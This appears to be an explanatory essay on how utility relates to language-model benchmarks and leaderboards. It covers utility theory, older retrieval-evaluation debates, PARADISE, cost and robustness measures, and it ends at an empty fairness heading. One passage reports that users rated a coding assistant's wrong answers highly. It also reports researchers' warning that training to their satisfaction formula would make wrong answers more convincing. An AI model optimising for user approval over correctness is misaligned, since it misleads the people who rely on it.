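# What utility means in the evaluation of language models, and how it relates to what users value

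## What is utility, and what is a benchmark?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever text a person gives it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Researchers usually compare models by writing a set of questions, running every model on them and publishing the scores as a ranking. But someone choosing a model mostly wants to know how much good it will do them. Economists call that benefit utility, and they have a body of theory about when it can be expressed as a number. A test score in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) may track utility well or badly, and may track it better for some people than for others.

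### Utility

The utility of a good is the benefit a person gets from it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, took this definition from an economics textbook and were, by their own account, the first to use it to criticise rankings of language models. In their example, a consumer assigns 10 "utils" to two apples and 8 to one orange. The figures represent which option the consumer prefers and by how much, though the size of the difference is harder to justify than it looks.

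Ordinal utility represents only the order of someone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent this order, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 900. Ordinal utility is enough to describe a choice between certain outcomes, but averages of it mean nothing. Suppose one gamble has an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

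In cardinal utility, the size of the gaps between options also has meaning. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these gaps using gambles. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we adjust the odds until the traveller has no preference between the two. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then the utility of Bangkok is 0.75.

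That figure is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Ranking gambles this way assumes that the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, treat any system that generates text as a lottery over all the texts it might produce, where the utility of a text is how good the reader perceives it to be. The expected utility of a model that usually writes excellent text but occasionally writes terrible text can be calculated in the same way.

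The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, however. The traveller could have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have been 4. If *u* is the first set of numbers and *u′* is the second, then *u′* = 4*u* + 1. In general, if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *a*·*u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, but neither is more correct.

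There is a known formula for converting one temperature scale to another, but none for converting one person's utility scale to another's. If two travellers share the same ordering and are both indifferent at odds of 3/4, their utilities match exactly. Yet, as the encyclopedia points out, one might love the idea of going to Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their choices would be identical, so we can't tell from them whether it does more good to send the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok, or the other way round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons between people have no meaning, and that one can say only whether a given person is better off under one option than another. Amartya Sen later built a framework that allows richer comparisons, but each kind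 requires its own assumption, such as that two people's levels of welfare are comparable, or that their gains and losses are. Anyone who adds up or averages utilities across people is making some such assumption, whether or not they state it.

"Utility" has two other uses in writing about AI, and both can mislead. In the phrase "privacy–utility trade-off", it usually means task performance, such as accuracy, which drops when developers protect the model's training data. In research on whether models have preferences of their own, utilities are numbers fitted to a model's choices, so they describe what the model favours rather than what anyone gains from it.

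### Benchmark, metric and leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, written so that a web search won't reveal the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with access to the web.

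The scoring rule can greatly affect a model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs this test, requires the model to write "Answer:" followed by a letter. A model that picks the right option but words it differently gets no points for the question, and some models have scored worse than random guessing for this reason alone.

A metric turns the individual marks into one figure. For GPQA Diamond the metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so 189 right answers out of 198 make 95.45%. A leaderboard then ranks the models by that figure, though some leaderboards use people's votes instead. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard, dated 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 95.45%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. First and third place are about one and a half questions apart. When scores are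 this close, evaluators call the benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models. Vals AI has now archived the page.

The same table lists each model's price and latency, or waiting time, but neither affects the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a latency of about 66 seconds and cost $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $12 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had a latency of 58 seconds and cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

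People use these terms differently. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count the leaderboard as part of the benchmark, along with the problem, dataset and metric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark, and notes that its usage differs.

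Strictly, a score of 95.45% shows only that the model got those marks on those questions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the score can also be used to predict the model's accuracy on new questions of the same kind if the test questions played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from the same source as the new ones, and are numerous. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that evaluators may not make clear which one they are estimating.

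Using the score to judge the quality that the test is supposed to measure requires a larger inference. The International Network's guide calls this quality the measurement construct. For GPQA Diamond, it might be the ability to answer graduate-level science questions or, more ambitiously, scientific reasoning. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. The guide warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour what is easy to score by machine over what they wanted to know.

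Utility is further away still, since a model could reason well about science and be of no use to someone who needs a polite letter to a landlord. "Human uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the system, would come closer, but the guide lists them as outside its scope.

### Whose utility?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's 2020 paper is about practitioners, the people or organisations that choose a model and put it to use. In the paper, "user" mostly means the practitioner, who is often not the end user, the person who reads the model's output or acts on it. If a company buys a model to summarise job applications, the company is the practitioner and the recruiter who reads the summaries is the end user. The applicants are third parties, who are affected by the output but neither chose the model nor see what it writes.

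These people can want different things from the same system. In the International Network's guide, a hiring tool might be set up to miss as few strong candidates as possible or to filter out as many unqualified ones as possible, depending on the business's objectives. A good candidate whom the tool wrongly rejects has a large stake in that decision but no say in it. Sometimes one person has more than one role, as when a student pays for a chatbot and uses it to revise for an exam.

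### Two users, three models

Two practitioners can disagree about which model is best without either being wrong, even when they have no third parties to consider. In the invented figures below, Model A is accurate but slow and expensive, Model C is fast and cheap but makes more mistakes, and Model B is in between.

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Cents per answer | Utility to the solicitor | Utility to the shop |
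|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 40 | 10 | 86.0 | 32 |
| B | 86% | 10 | 4 | 84.2 | 68 |
| C | 78% | 2 | 1 | 77.6 | 74 |

The solicitor puts a few hard questions to a model each day and can wait for the answers. Let one percentage point of accuracy be worth one unit of utility. The solicitor takes off 0.1 units for each second of waiting and 0.2 for each cent, so Model A is worth 92 − 4 − 2 = 86. The shop runs a chat window in which thousands of customers ask short questions and leave if nothing happens. It takes off a full unit for each second and two for each cent, which brings Model A down to 92 − 40 − 20 = 32. The solicitor therefore ranks the models A, B, C, the same order as a leaderboard based on accuracy, and the shop ranks them C, B, A. (A weighted sum is itself a simplification, because it assumes that the tenth second of waiting costs as much as the first.)

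Suppose now that the two must share one model. Adding up the last two columns can't settle which model they should choose, because the units are arbitrary. As the columns stand, Model B has the highest total, with 152.2 to C's 151.6. Multiplying all the shop's numbers by four leaves its preferences unchanged, but C then beats B by 373.6 to 356.2. If the solicitor's numbers are multiplied by thirty instead, A beats B by 2,612 to 2,594. Both columns count a point of accuracy as one, but that doesn't give them a common unit, because a point of accuracy may matter far more to a solicitor with a case at stake than to a shop answering questions about opening hours.

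### What people say, what they choose and what is good for them

The weights in the example were made up. There are two main ways to find real people's weights. The first is to ask them, which yields a stated preference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest, for example, asking practitioners how much they would pay per thousand calls to a model of a given size and speed. The second is to infer what people want from what they choose, use or pay for, which yields a revealed preference. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, one option counts as at least as good as another if the person picked it when both were available.

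Neither method directly reveals what someone wants. People's answers may reflect a wish for privacy or status, and their choices can depend on what else is on offer. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but who leaves in a hurry on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. By the simple rule, the first choice shows that tea is at least as good as home and the second shows the reverse, so the visitor counts as indifferent between them, even though the offer of cocaine changed the choice. Choices between language models are also hard to interpret because, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, developers seldom publish usage figures and practitioners may pick a model without knowing much about the alternatives.

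What is good for a person is a separate question. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) sorts the philosophical theories into three families. The first holds that people are well off to the extent that they have certain states of mind, such as happiness. The second holds that they are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education or friendship, whether or not they want them. The third holds that they are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. Stated and revealed preferences seem most relevant to this third family.

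Philosophers disagree about which preferences count towards utility. People's actual preferences may favour an option that harms them because they mistakenly believe it will help. People may also choose out of duty or habit, with no thought of their own benefit. Some philosophers therefore appeal to the ideal preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought, which nobody can observe. Fumagalli defends a middle position that counts the preferences a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. The difference matters for evaluating a chatbot. Someone who prefers a confident medical answer to a hesitant one, without being able to tell which is correct, is expressing an actual preference that they might well reverse after talking to a doctor.

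## Does a useful system satisfy its users or improve their work?

Long before large language models existed, researchers argued about whether to trust what people want or look at what helps them. In the 1970s the argument was about document retrieval systems, which take a request and return a list of documents.

The usual test of these systems worked much like a modern benchmark. Experimenters took a fixed collection of documents and a set of questions, and had experts mark the documents relevant to each question. They then calculated recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the system found, and precision, the share of the documents it found that were relevant. If a collection holds 50 relevant documents and the system returns 20 documents, of which 10 are relevant, its recall is 20% and its precision is 50%. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* states the test's underlying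 assumption that a system with better recall and precision will satisfy its users more.

### Cooper: ask what it was worth

William Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, proposed starting from the user instead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use a retrieval system to meet an information need of their own.
2. The person with the need is the best judge of how well the results met it.
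3. So the user's own estimate of what the results were worth would be a near-ideal measure of the system, if someone could put a proper number on it.
4. A practical measure is good to the extent that it gives the same verdicts as the ideal one.

In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973), Cooper suggested dollars as a possible unit of utility. The evaluator would ask users how much they would have paid to use the system. Their answers are stated preferences, and even in dollars they aren't comparable between people, since a law firm may offer more than a student for the same amount of help.

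Cooper called this procedure naive and impractical, but used it as a standard for choosing between more practical measures. One way to choose is to work out which assumptions would make a practical measure agree with the ideal one. Precision, for example, could stand in for the user's valuation only if every relevant document were worth about the same to the user, including one that repeats the previous one. The other way is to measure by experiment how closely the two agree.

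In *A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. II. Users, Questions, and Effectiveness*, Saracevic and Kantor (1988) later put a version of the dollar question to 40 people, mostly academics and graduate students. Each had supplied a question from their own work and received the results of several searches on it. Eighteen said they couldn't assign a dollar value to the results, 12 valued them below $50, and three valued them above $200. Unlike Cooper's version, the question didn't ask what people would give up, but the answers suggest that many users have no such figure in mind.

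### Soergel: look at what the user does next

Dagobert Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, agreed that evaluators should measure utility but disagreed about what it was:

1. People search for documents in order to do something else, such as treat a patient or write a report.
2. They can be content with results that do little for that work, especially if someone asks them as soon as the results arrive.
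3. So the utility of a search is the improvement it makes to the user's performance of the task.

The two also disagreed about recall. Cooper held that recall alone was not a meaningful measure of a system. Soergel thought its importance depends on the task, and that it can be vital, irrelevant or even harmful. Someone who wants one good introduction to a subject gains nothing from thirty more, and wastes time reading them. A lawyer checking whether an invention is new may need the one document the search missed, but could still be satisfied with the results because nothing in them would reveal the omission.

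*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes a similar case from a real lawsuit. Two lawyers defending a large company had almost 40,000 documents to search, about 350,000 pages. They said that they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and that they considered all of that 75% essential to the defence. They wrote 51 requests, which two paralegals turned into searches on an IBM system called STAIRS. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer judged it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

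Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain other relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated both figures, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure was probably too high, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

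The main reason was that people describe the same thing in different ways. The paralegals searched for "accident", but the people who might have been to blame for it had written about an "unfortunate situation". In another case the evaluators traced a piece of equipment through five names, spent more than 40 hours searching, and stopped only because they ran out of time. The lawyers had no reason to suspect any of this, because about four in five of the documents they received were relevant and they couldn't see the ones the searches had missed.

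This supports Soergel's second premise, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Blair and Maron measured recall, not the quality of the legal defence, so the link to task performance rests on the lawyers' own statement of what they needed. The lawyers were also very good judges of individual documents, and their verdicts hardly changed when Blair and Maron sent them some of the same sets again. But they couldn't judge how much was missing. A supporter of Cooper could therefore say that the right measure is what the lawyers would have paid for the searches had they known what was missing, which is close to the informed preferences that Fumagalli defends. But someone would have to find the missing documents to inform the lawyers, and that would make Cooper's measure about as expensive as Soergel's. Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

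The users in Saracevic and Kantor's study also seem to have responded to what they could see. When a user's satisfaction was above average, the odds that a search on that user's question had above-average precision were about 2.5 times as high. Satisfaction had no significant relation to recall. This is only a rough test, because each user rated the combined results of nine searches, while the researchers calculated recall for each search separately. The researchers also asked users how much the results had contributed to solving their research problem. On five-point scales, 24 of the 40 users gave one of the top two scores for satisfaction and 18 did for contribution, so some users rated their satisfaction higher than the results' contribution to their work.

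### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

In a 1996 book on evaluating language processing systems, Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic evaluation. An intrinsic evaluation judges a system against its own objective, while an extrinsic evaluation judges it by its function in a wider setup, which includes the people who use it and their work. For a program that summarises reports, an intrinsic evaluation might compare its summaries with ones written by experts. An extrinsic evaluation might give the summaries to managers and test whether the managers make better or faster decisions about which reports to read in full.

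Recall and precision are intrinsic measures, and Soergel's is extrinsic. Cooper's is harder to classify, since it concerns the user's benefit but relies on the user's opinion of the output. An extrinsic result depends on the setup as much as on the system, since the same summaries might save a manager time but mislead an auditor who needed the footnotes.

A better intrinsic score doesn't guarantee a better extrinsic one. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2020) note that in earlier studies, which used simple search tasks, people did not always perform significantly better with more effective search engines. Researchers now run trials to test whether the same is true of language models. Some textbooks still use "utility" much as Cooper did. *A broader perspective*, a section of an online textbook hosted by Stanford's language processing group, describes human utility as how satisfied each user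 is with the results, though it counts the time taken to complete a task as one measure of satisfaction.

### PARADISE: combining success and satisfaction

By the 1990s people could get train times by talking to a computer, but even a successful conversation could be tiresome. In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two such systems. Agent A checked each detail with a yes-or-no question. Agent B included its understanding of the last answer in its next question, and the caller had to object if it was wrong. Agent A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers had no way to tell whether success or length mattered more.

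Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to find out and illustrated it with invented data for the two train agents, based loosely on the earlier results.

The first step is to define the task by the information that the caller and the system must exchange. Here they must exchange the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. A caller who wants an evening train from Torino to Milano should finish with those details and an 8 p.m. departure, whatever course the conversation takes. This lets evaluators compare systems with very different styles.

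The next step is to measure success. In 100 conversations there are 400 items to get right. Agent A gets 318 of them right, or 79.5%, and Agent B gets 236, or 59%. Some of these could be right by luck, so Walker and colleagues use a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of items that are right, and P(E) is the proportion expected to be right by chance, which is 0.079 for both agents. Kappa is 1 when every item is right and 0 when the system does no better than chance. Agent A's kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777, and Agent B's is 0.555.

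Evaluators then count the costs, which are things a good conversation should minimize, such as the number of utterances. In the sample conversations, Agent A needs 23 utterances to find the train and Agent B needs 10. Another possible cost is the number of repairs, which are utterances spent correcting misunderstandings.

Kappa and the costs are in different units, so each has to be put on a common scale. To do this, evaluators subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. In a smaller set of 16 conversations that Walker and colleagues made up for this step, the average length is 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9. A conversation of 23 utterances therefore scores (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83, which means that it is shorter than average. If N stands for this conversion, the overall score is:

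Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here α is the weight on success, each cᵢ is a cost, and each wᵢ is the weight on that cost. The symbol Σ sums the weighted costs.

After each conversation, callers rate their satisfaction in a survey. Evaluators then use linear regression to find the weights that best predict these ratings from success, repairs and length. In the invented data, the weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, which lower the score. Together these two account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Length is left out, partly because long conversations are mostly the ones with many repairs. Agent B averages 0.44 to Agent A's −0.44, even though Agent A gets more of the details right. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

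Other weights would reverse the result. Suppose that only length counts against a conversation, and that kappa measures its success. In the same 16 conversations, Agent A's average kappa is about 0.48 standard deviations higher than Agent B's, and its conversations are about 1.15 standard deviations longer. If success and length have equal weight, Agent B scores higher by about 0.7. If success has three times the weight, Agent A scores higher by about 0.3. The agents tie when success has about 2.4 times the weight of length. Someone travelling to a job interview might well give success more weight than that, and a commuter with a train every ten minutes might give it less. They are like the solicitor and the shop, except that PARADISE estimates their weights from data. A single regression on all callers would give one set of weights, which might suit neither of them.

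Walker and colleagues acknowledge that kappa can't distinguish a good solution from one that is only correct, such as an express train from a slow one. PARADISE also has a problem that goes back to Soergel, because it measures success separately from satisfaction but weights success by how well it predicts satisfaction. If callers were equally happy with right and wrong train times, the regression would give success no weight, and a system that gave wrong times could still get a high score.

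### Do the weights carry over to other systems?

Once evaluators have the weights, they can predict satisfaction without more surveys. But Walker and colleagues warned against applying one system's weights to another before testing many tasks and styles of conversation. In 2000, Walker, Candace Kamm and Diane Litman tried this with real data from three spoken dialogue systems and reported that their models of satisfaction generalised well across them.

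Those systems were all built to complete tasks. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* that the ideal conversation with such a system is as short as possible, whereas developers of social chatbots usually want longer ones. Length would then count in a chatbot's favour, so its weight might even need the opposite sign. They also require any automatic evaluation method to agree with human judgements, but warn that user feedback isn't always reliable.

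At the SIGDIAL conference in August 2026, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues presented *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, which applied PARADISE to a modern coding assistant. They asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. For each requirement, Copilot had to assess how far the program satisfied it, explain why and point to the relevant code. The programmers rated these answers, and the researchers compared them with two experts' answers.

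One requirement was that the program should have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant cited a file for resetting passwords instead, and the participant marked "strongly agree". Across the study, participants rated the assistant's verdicts 3.27 out of 4 on average, but the verdicts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a figure between 0 and 1, was only 0.381. Participants rated the code locations highest, at 3.34, although precision and recall there were both around 15%. Unlike the lawyers in 1985, who couldn't see what was missing, these programmers had the wrong answers in front of them.

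The researchers then ran the PARADISE regression with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and kept three. Users were less satisfied when answers were wordy and when the assistant supplied information in many turns, and more satisfied when it took the initiative. The number of turns in which the assistant supplied information is almost a measure of conversation length, since its correlation with the number of turns was 0.98. Task success was the last predictor removed, and the researchers concluded that whether the assistant was right did not predict satisfaction.

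That conclusion is stronger than the regression can support. The regression used only 32 conversations, so a real but moderate effect of success could easily fail to reach significance. Its p-value was 0.134, against a threshold of 0.05. The measure of success also ran as high as 1.80, so it wasn't the kappa that Walker and colleagues had defined, which can't exceed 1. The gap between the ratings and the experts' answers doesn't depend on the regression, and is better evidence that users can be satisfied with wrong answers. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues advise developers not to train an assistant to score well on their formula, because they expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing without improving its accuracy.

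## How does what a leaderboard rewards differ from what a practitioner needs?

PARADISE used callers' ratings to estimate how much weight they gave to each aspect of a conversation. Most leaderboards don't estimate weights and rank models by accuracy or something close to it, which in effect gives everything else a weight of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2020 that this makes a leaderboard a poor guide for practitioners, and they used the economics of consumer choice to show where what leaderboards reward differs from what practitioners need.

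### The leaderboard as a consumer

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat both the practitioner and the leaderboard as consumers of models. It might seem more natural to call the leaderboard a product, since practitioners read it to help them choose. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that view, but point out that a product has no utility function, so there would be nothing to compare with the practitioner's. If we imagine the leaderboard as a consumer, its preferences are completely visible: it prefers the first model to the second, the second to the third, and so on. In symbols:

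Leaderboard's utility = *f*(rank)

Practitioner's utility = *g*(accuracy, cost, speed, robustness, …)

Each practitioner has a different *g*, as the solicitor and the shop did.

Nobody knows the exact shape of the two utility functions. The argument assumes only that a better rank never lowers the leaderboard's utility, and that improving one quality of a model while the others stay the same never lowers the practitioner's. These assumptions are enough to compare which qualities affect each utility. The comparison doesn't require a common unit because the two utilities are never added together.

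The difference between what a leaderboard rewards and what a practitioner needs matters because developers compete for rank and so have a reason to work on whatever raises it.

### Rank and accuracy

On a leaderboard, an improvement in accuracy counts only if the model overtakes another one, so the leaderboard's utility rises in steps as accuracy increases. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the practitioner's utility as rising smoothly, so any gain in accuracy adds to it.

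One paper gives the example of a task on which a simple model based on counts of word sequences scores 78%, an older type of neural network scores 81%, and a large model based on BERT, which Google released in 2018, scores 92%. Some practitioners would be happy with a light model that scores about 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers no reason to build one. These practitioners are under-served, while those who want a model close to the best have many options. The paper finds this pattern on the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most of the models were large and scored above 85%.

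The staircase is only part of the reason no one builds the light model. The leaderboard also gives no credit for lightness, and most of the credit goes to the top. If the leaderboard held only those three models, a new one at 85% would take second place, but so would one at 91%, however large, and neither would take first. On a crowded leaderboard like SNLI's, the light model would also rank near the bottom.

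Describing a practitioner's utility as a smooth slope is also too simple. The paper says that this utility is "non-decreasing" in accuracy, which allows for flat stretches, but also that a gain in accuracy "will yield some increase in utility, however small", which rules them out. Suppose a company sorts incoming mail under a contract that requires 90% accuracy, with no bonus for doing better. It gains nothing by going from 78% to 85% or from 90% to 92%, so its utility also has a step, at 90%.

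There are two replies. First, the company can't be sure that a model that scores 90% on a benchmark will reach 90% on its own mail, so a model that scores 92% is safer. The company's expected utility can therefore rise smoothly with the benchmark score, even though its actual utility doesn't. Second, the company's threshold stays at 90% whatever other developers do, while a leaderboard's thresholds move every time someone submits a better model, so a model can drop from first place to third and still sort the mail just as well.

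For some practitioners, rank itself is useful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention researchers who fear that a reviewer will reject their paper if their model isn't the best on record. A manager may find it easier to justify a purchase to the board if the model is in first place, though the staff who have to use the model gain nothing from its rank. The researchers' and the manager's utility functions look more like the leaderboard's, but only because other people trust the leaderboard.

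### What an answer costs

The paper defines cost broadly, as any sacrifice someone makes to use a model, including its size, energy use, training time and latency. Leaderboards treated all of these as zero, so a model could come first and be worth nothing to a practitioner who couldn't run it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say this was true for a time with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It held the record on several tasks, but researchers couldn't fully reproduce it and OpenAI restricted access.

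Developers built more efficient models without any incentive from leaderboards. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language understanding. The paper claims only that leaderboards added nothing to the incentive to build such models, and that there would be more interest in them if leaderboards did.

Researchers later also called for counting the cost of agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations of agents must control for cost, and plotted accuracy against cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that evaluations still rarely reported cost. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and recorded each model's cost on each benchmark.

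They then drew a Pareto frontier for each benchmark, which shows the best accuracy available at each budget. A model is off the frontier if another is at least as accurate and costs less. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it, so practitioners could rule out most of them without deciding how much they would pay for extra accuracy.

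Kapoor and colleagues also let the frontier include mixtures of models, which can fill the gap at 85%. Someone who has the 81% and 92% models can send 4 of every 11 questions to the better one and average 85% (81 + 4/11 × 11). If the two models cost 1 cent and 12 cents per answer (invented figures), the mixture costs 5 cents. A new model with 85% accuracy would save money only if it cost less than that. However, someone whose phone can't hold the large model can't use the mixture.

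The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, shows the cost of running each agent beside its accuracy. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, two agents tie at 9.2%, but running the benchmark cost $111.11 with one and $1.74 with the other. The site is now a poor guide to the latest models because the team has stopped adding them to work on reliability instead. It also leaves out latency, because the researchers ran so many tasks in parallel that their timings wouldn't reflect normal use.

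Artificial Analysis reports time, price and cost per task, but none of these affects a model's place in its main ranking. That ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows three leading models from November 2026. The figures for Anthropic's model come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and those for Google's two models come from its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The words in brackets are settings for how much work the model does before it answers.

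| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 | 36 |

Neon beats Carbon in every column, so anyone who cares only about these three measures should prefer Neon. Fable scores four points higher than Neon but costs $20.10 more per task, or about $5 per extra point. A practitioner who values a point at less than $5 per task should therefore rank Neon first, which reverses the leaderboard's order. If someone paid $30 an hour has to wait for the answer, Fable's 23 extra minutes add about $11.50, and a point would need to be worth about $8 to justify choosing Fable.

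This index averages nine tests, and few people need all nine. For coding alone, Fable's lead disappears. Artificial Analysis tested each model inside its maker's own coding agent, with Fable on a slightly lower setting. Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, and Fable scored 58 at $15.47.

The dollar figures are also less reliable than they look. Until 30 November, Google sold Carbon at half price, which would have made it cheaper than Neon. Costs depend on which tasks the evaluator chooses, too. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, at $3.26 per task. In October, after Artificial Analysis had changed several of the tests, the figure for the same model and setting was $6.24. The price per token can also mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others. In the September comparison, Argon averaged 62,000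 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 27,000. Practitioners who want to know what they would pay need to try the models on some of their own work.

The missing light model seems to be less of a problem than it was in 2020. A practitioner can now often run the same model more cheaply by choosing a lower setting. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its lowest setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 on its highest, at $10.04. Developers also sell cheaper models that do nearly as well as expensive ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. It's hard to say how much of this is due to leaderboards that report cost, since customers want cheap models anyway.

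A ranking can reasonably ignore cost if its aim is to find out what the best models can do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark meant to track the progress of the strongest models. They limited it to fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and remark that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's criticism applies when practitioners use such a ranking to decide what to buy.

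### Robustness

A robust model keeps working when conditions change, for example when users phrase a request in an unexpected way or ask about an unfamiliar subject. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that practitioners benefit from robustness but a typical leaderboard does not reward it, because rank depends only on one set of test data. Developers can tune a model even to a secret test set by submitting it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the score.

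In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured robustness and related qualities separately from accuracy. One of their twelve measures is consistency. They run each task several times, and if an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose one agent solves every task on half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both are 50% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 0 and the second has 1. The second is easier to use, because once practitioners learn which tasks it can do, they can rely on it for those.

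Another measure divides an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1. An agent that fails when someone writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" scores lower. But a high score isn't a benefit in itself. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, and one that stays at 50% scores 1, but most people would be better off with the first.

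Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This supports the view that an accuracy ranking can miss what practitioners need. It doesn't show that leaderboards caused the gap, because reliability may be harder to improve than capability.

Some rankings do reward robustness. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a separate Decision Index, in which 15% of the score depends on whether a model answers consistently when the evaluators reorder the options, swap their labels or negate a yes-or-no question. However, this index covers a much narrower kind of work than the main one.

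Ehud Reiter's *I dont like leaderboards* adds two needs that even a robustness score can miss. Practitioners often want to guarantee a minimum level of quality, particularly where safety is at stake, but almost all leaderboards report averages. Practitioners also have to keep a system working as the world changes. Price lists for models omit the cost of this maintenance, which Reiter notes makes up most of the lifetime cost of successful software.

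### Fairness and third parties

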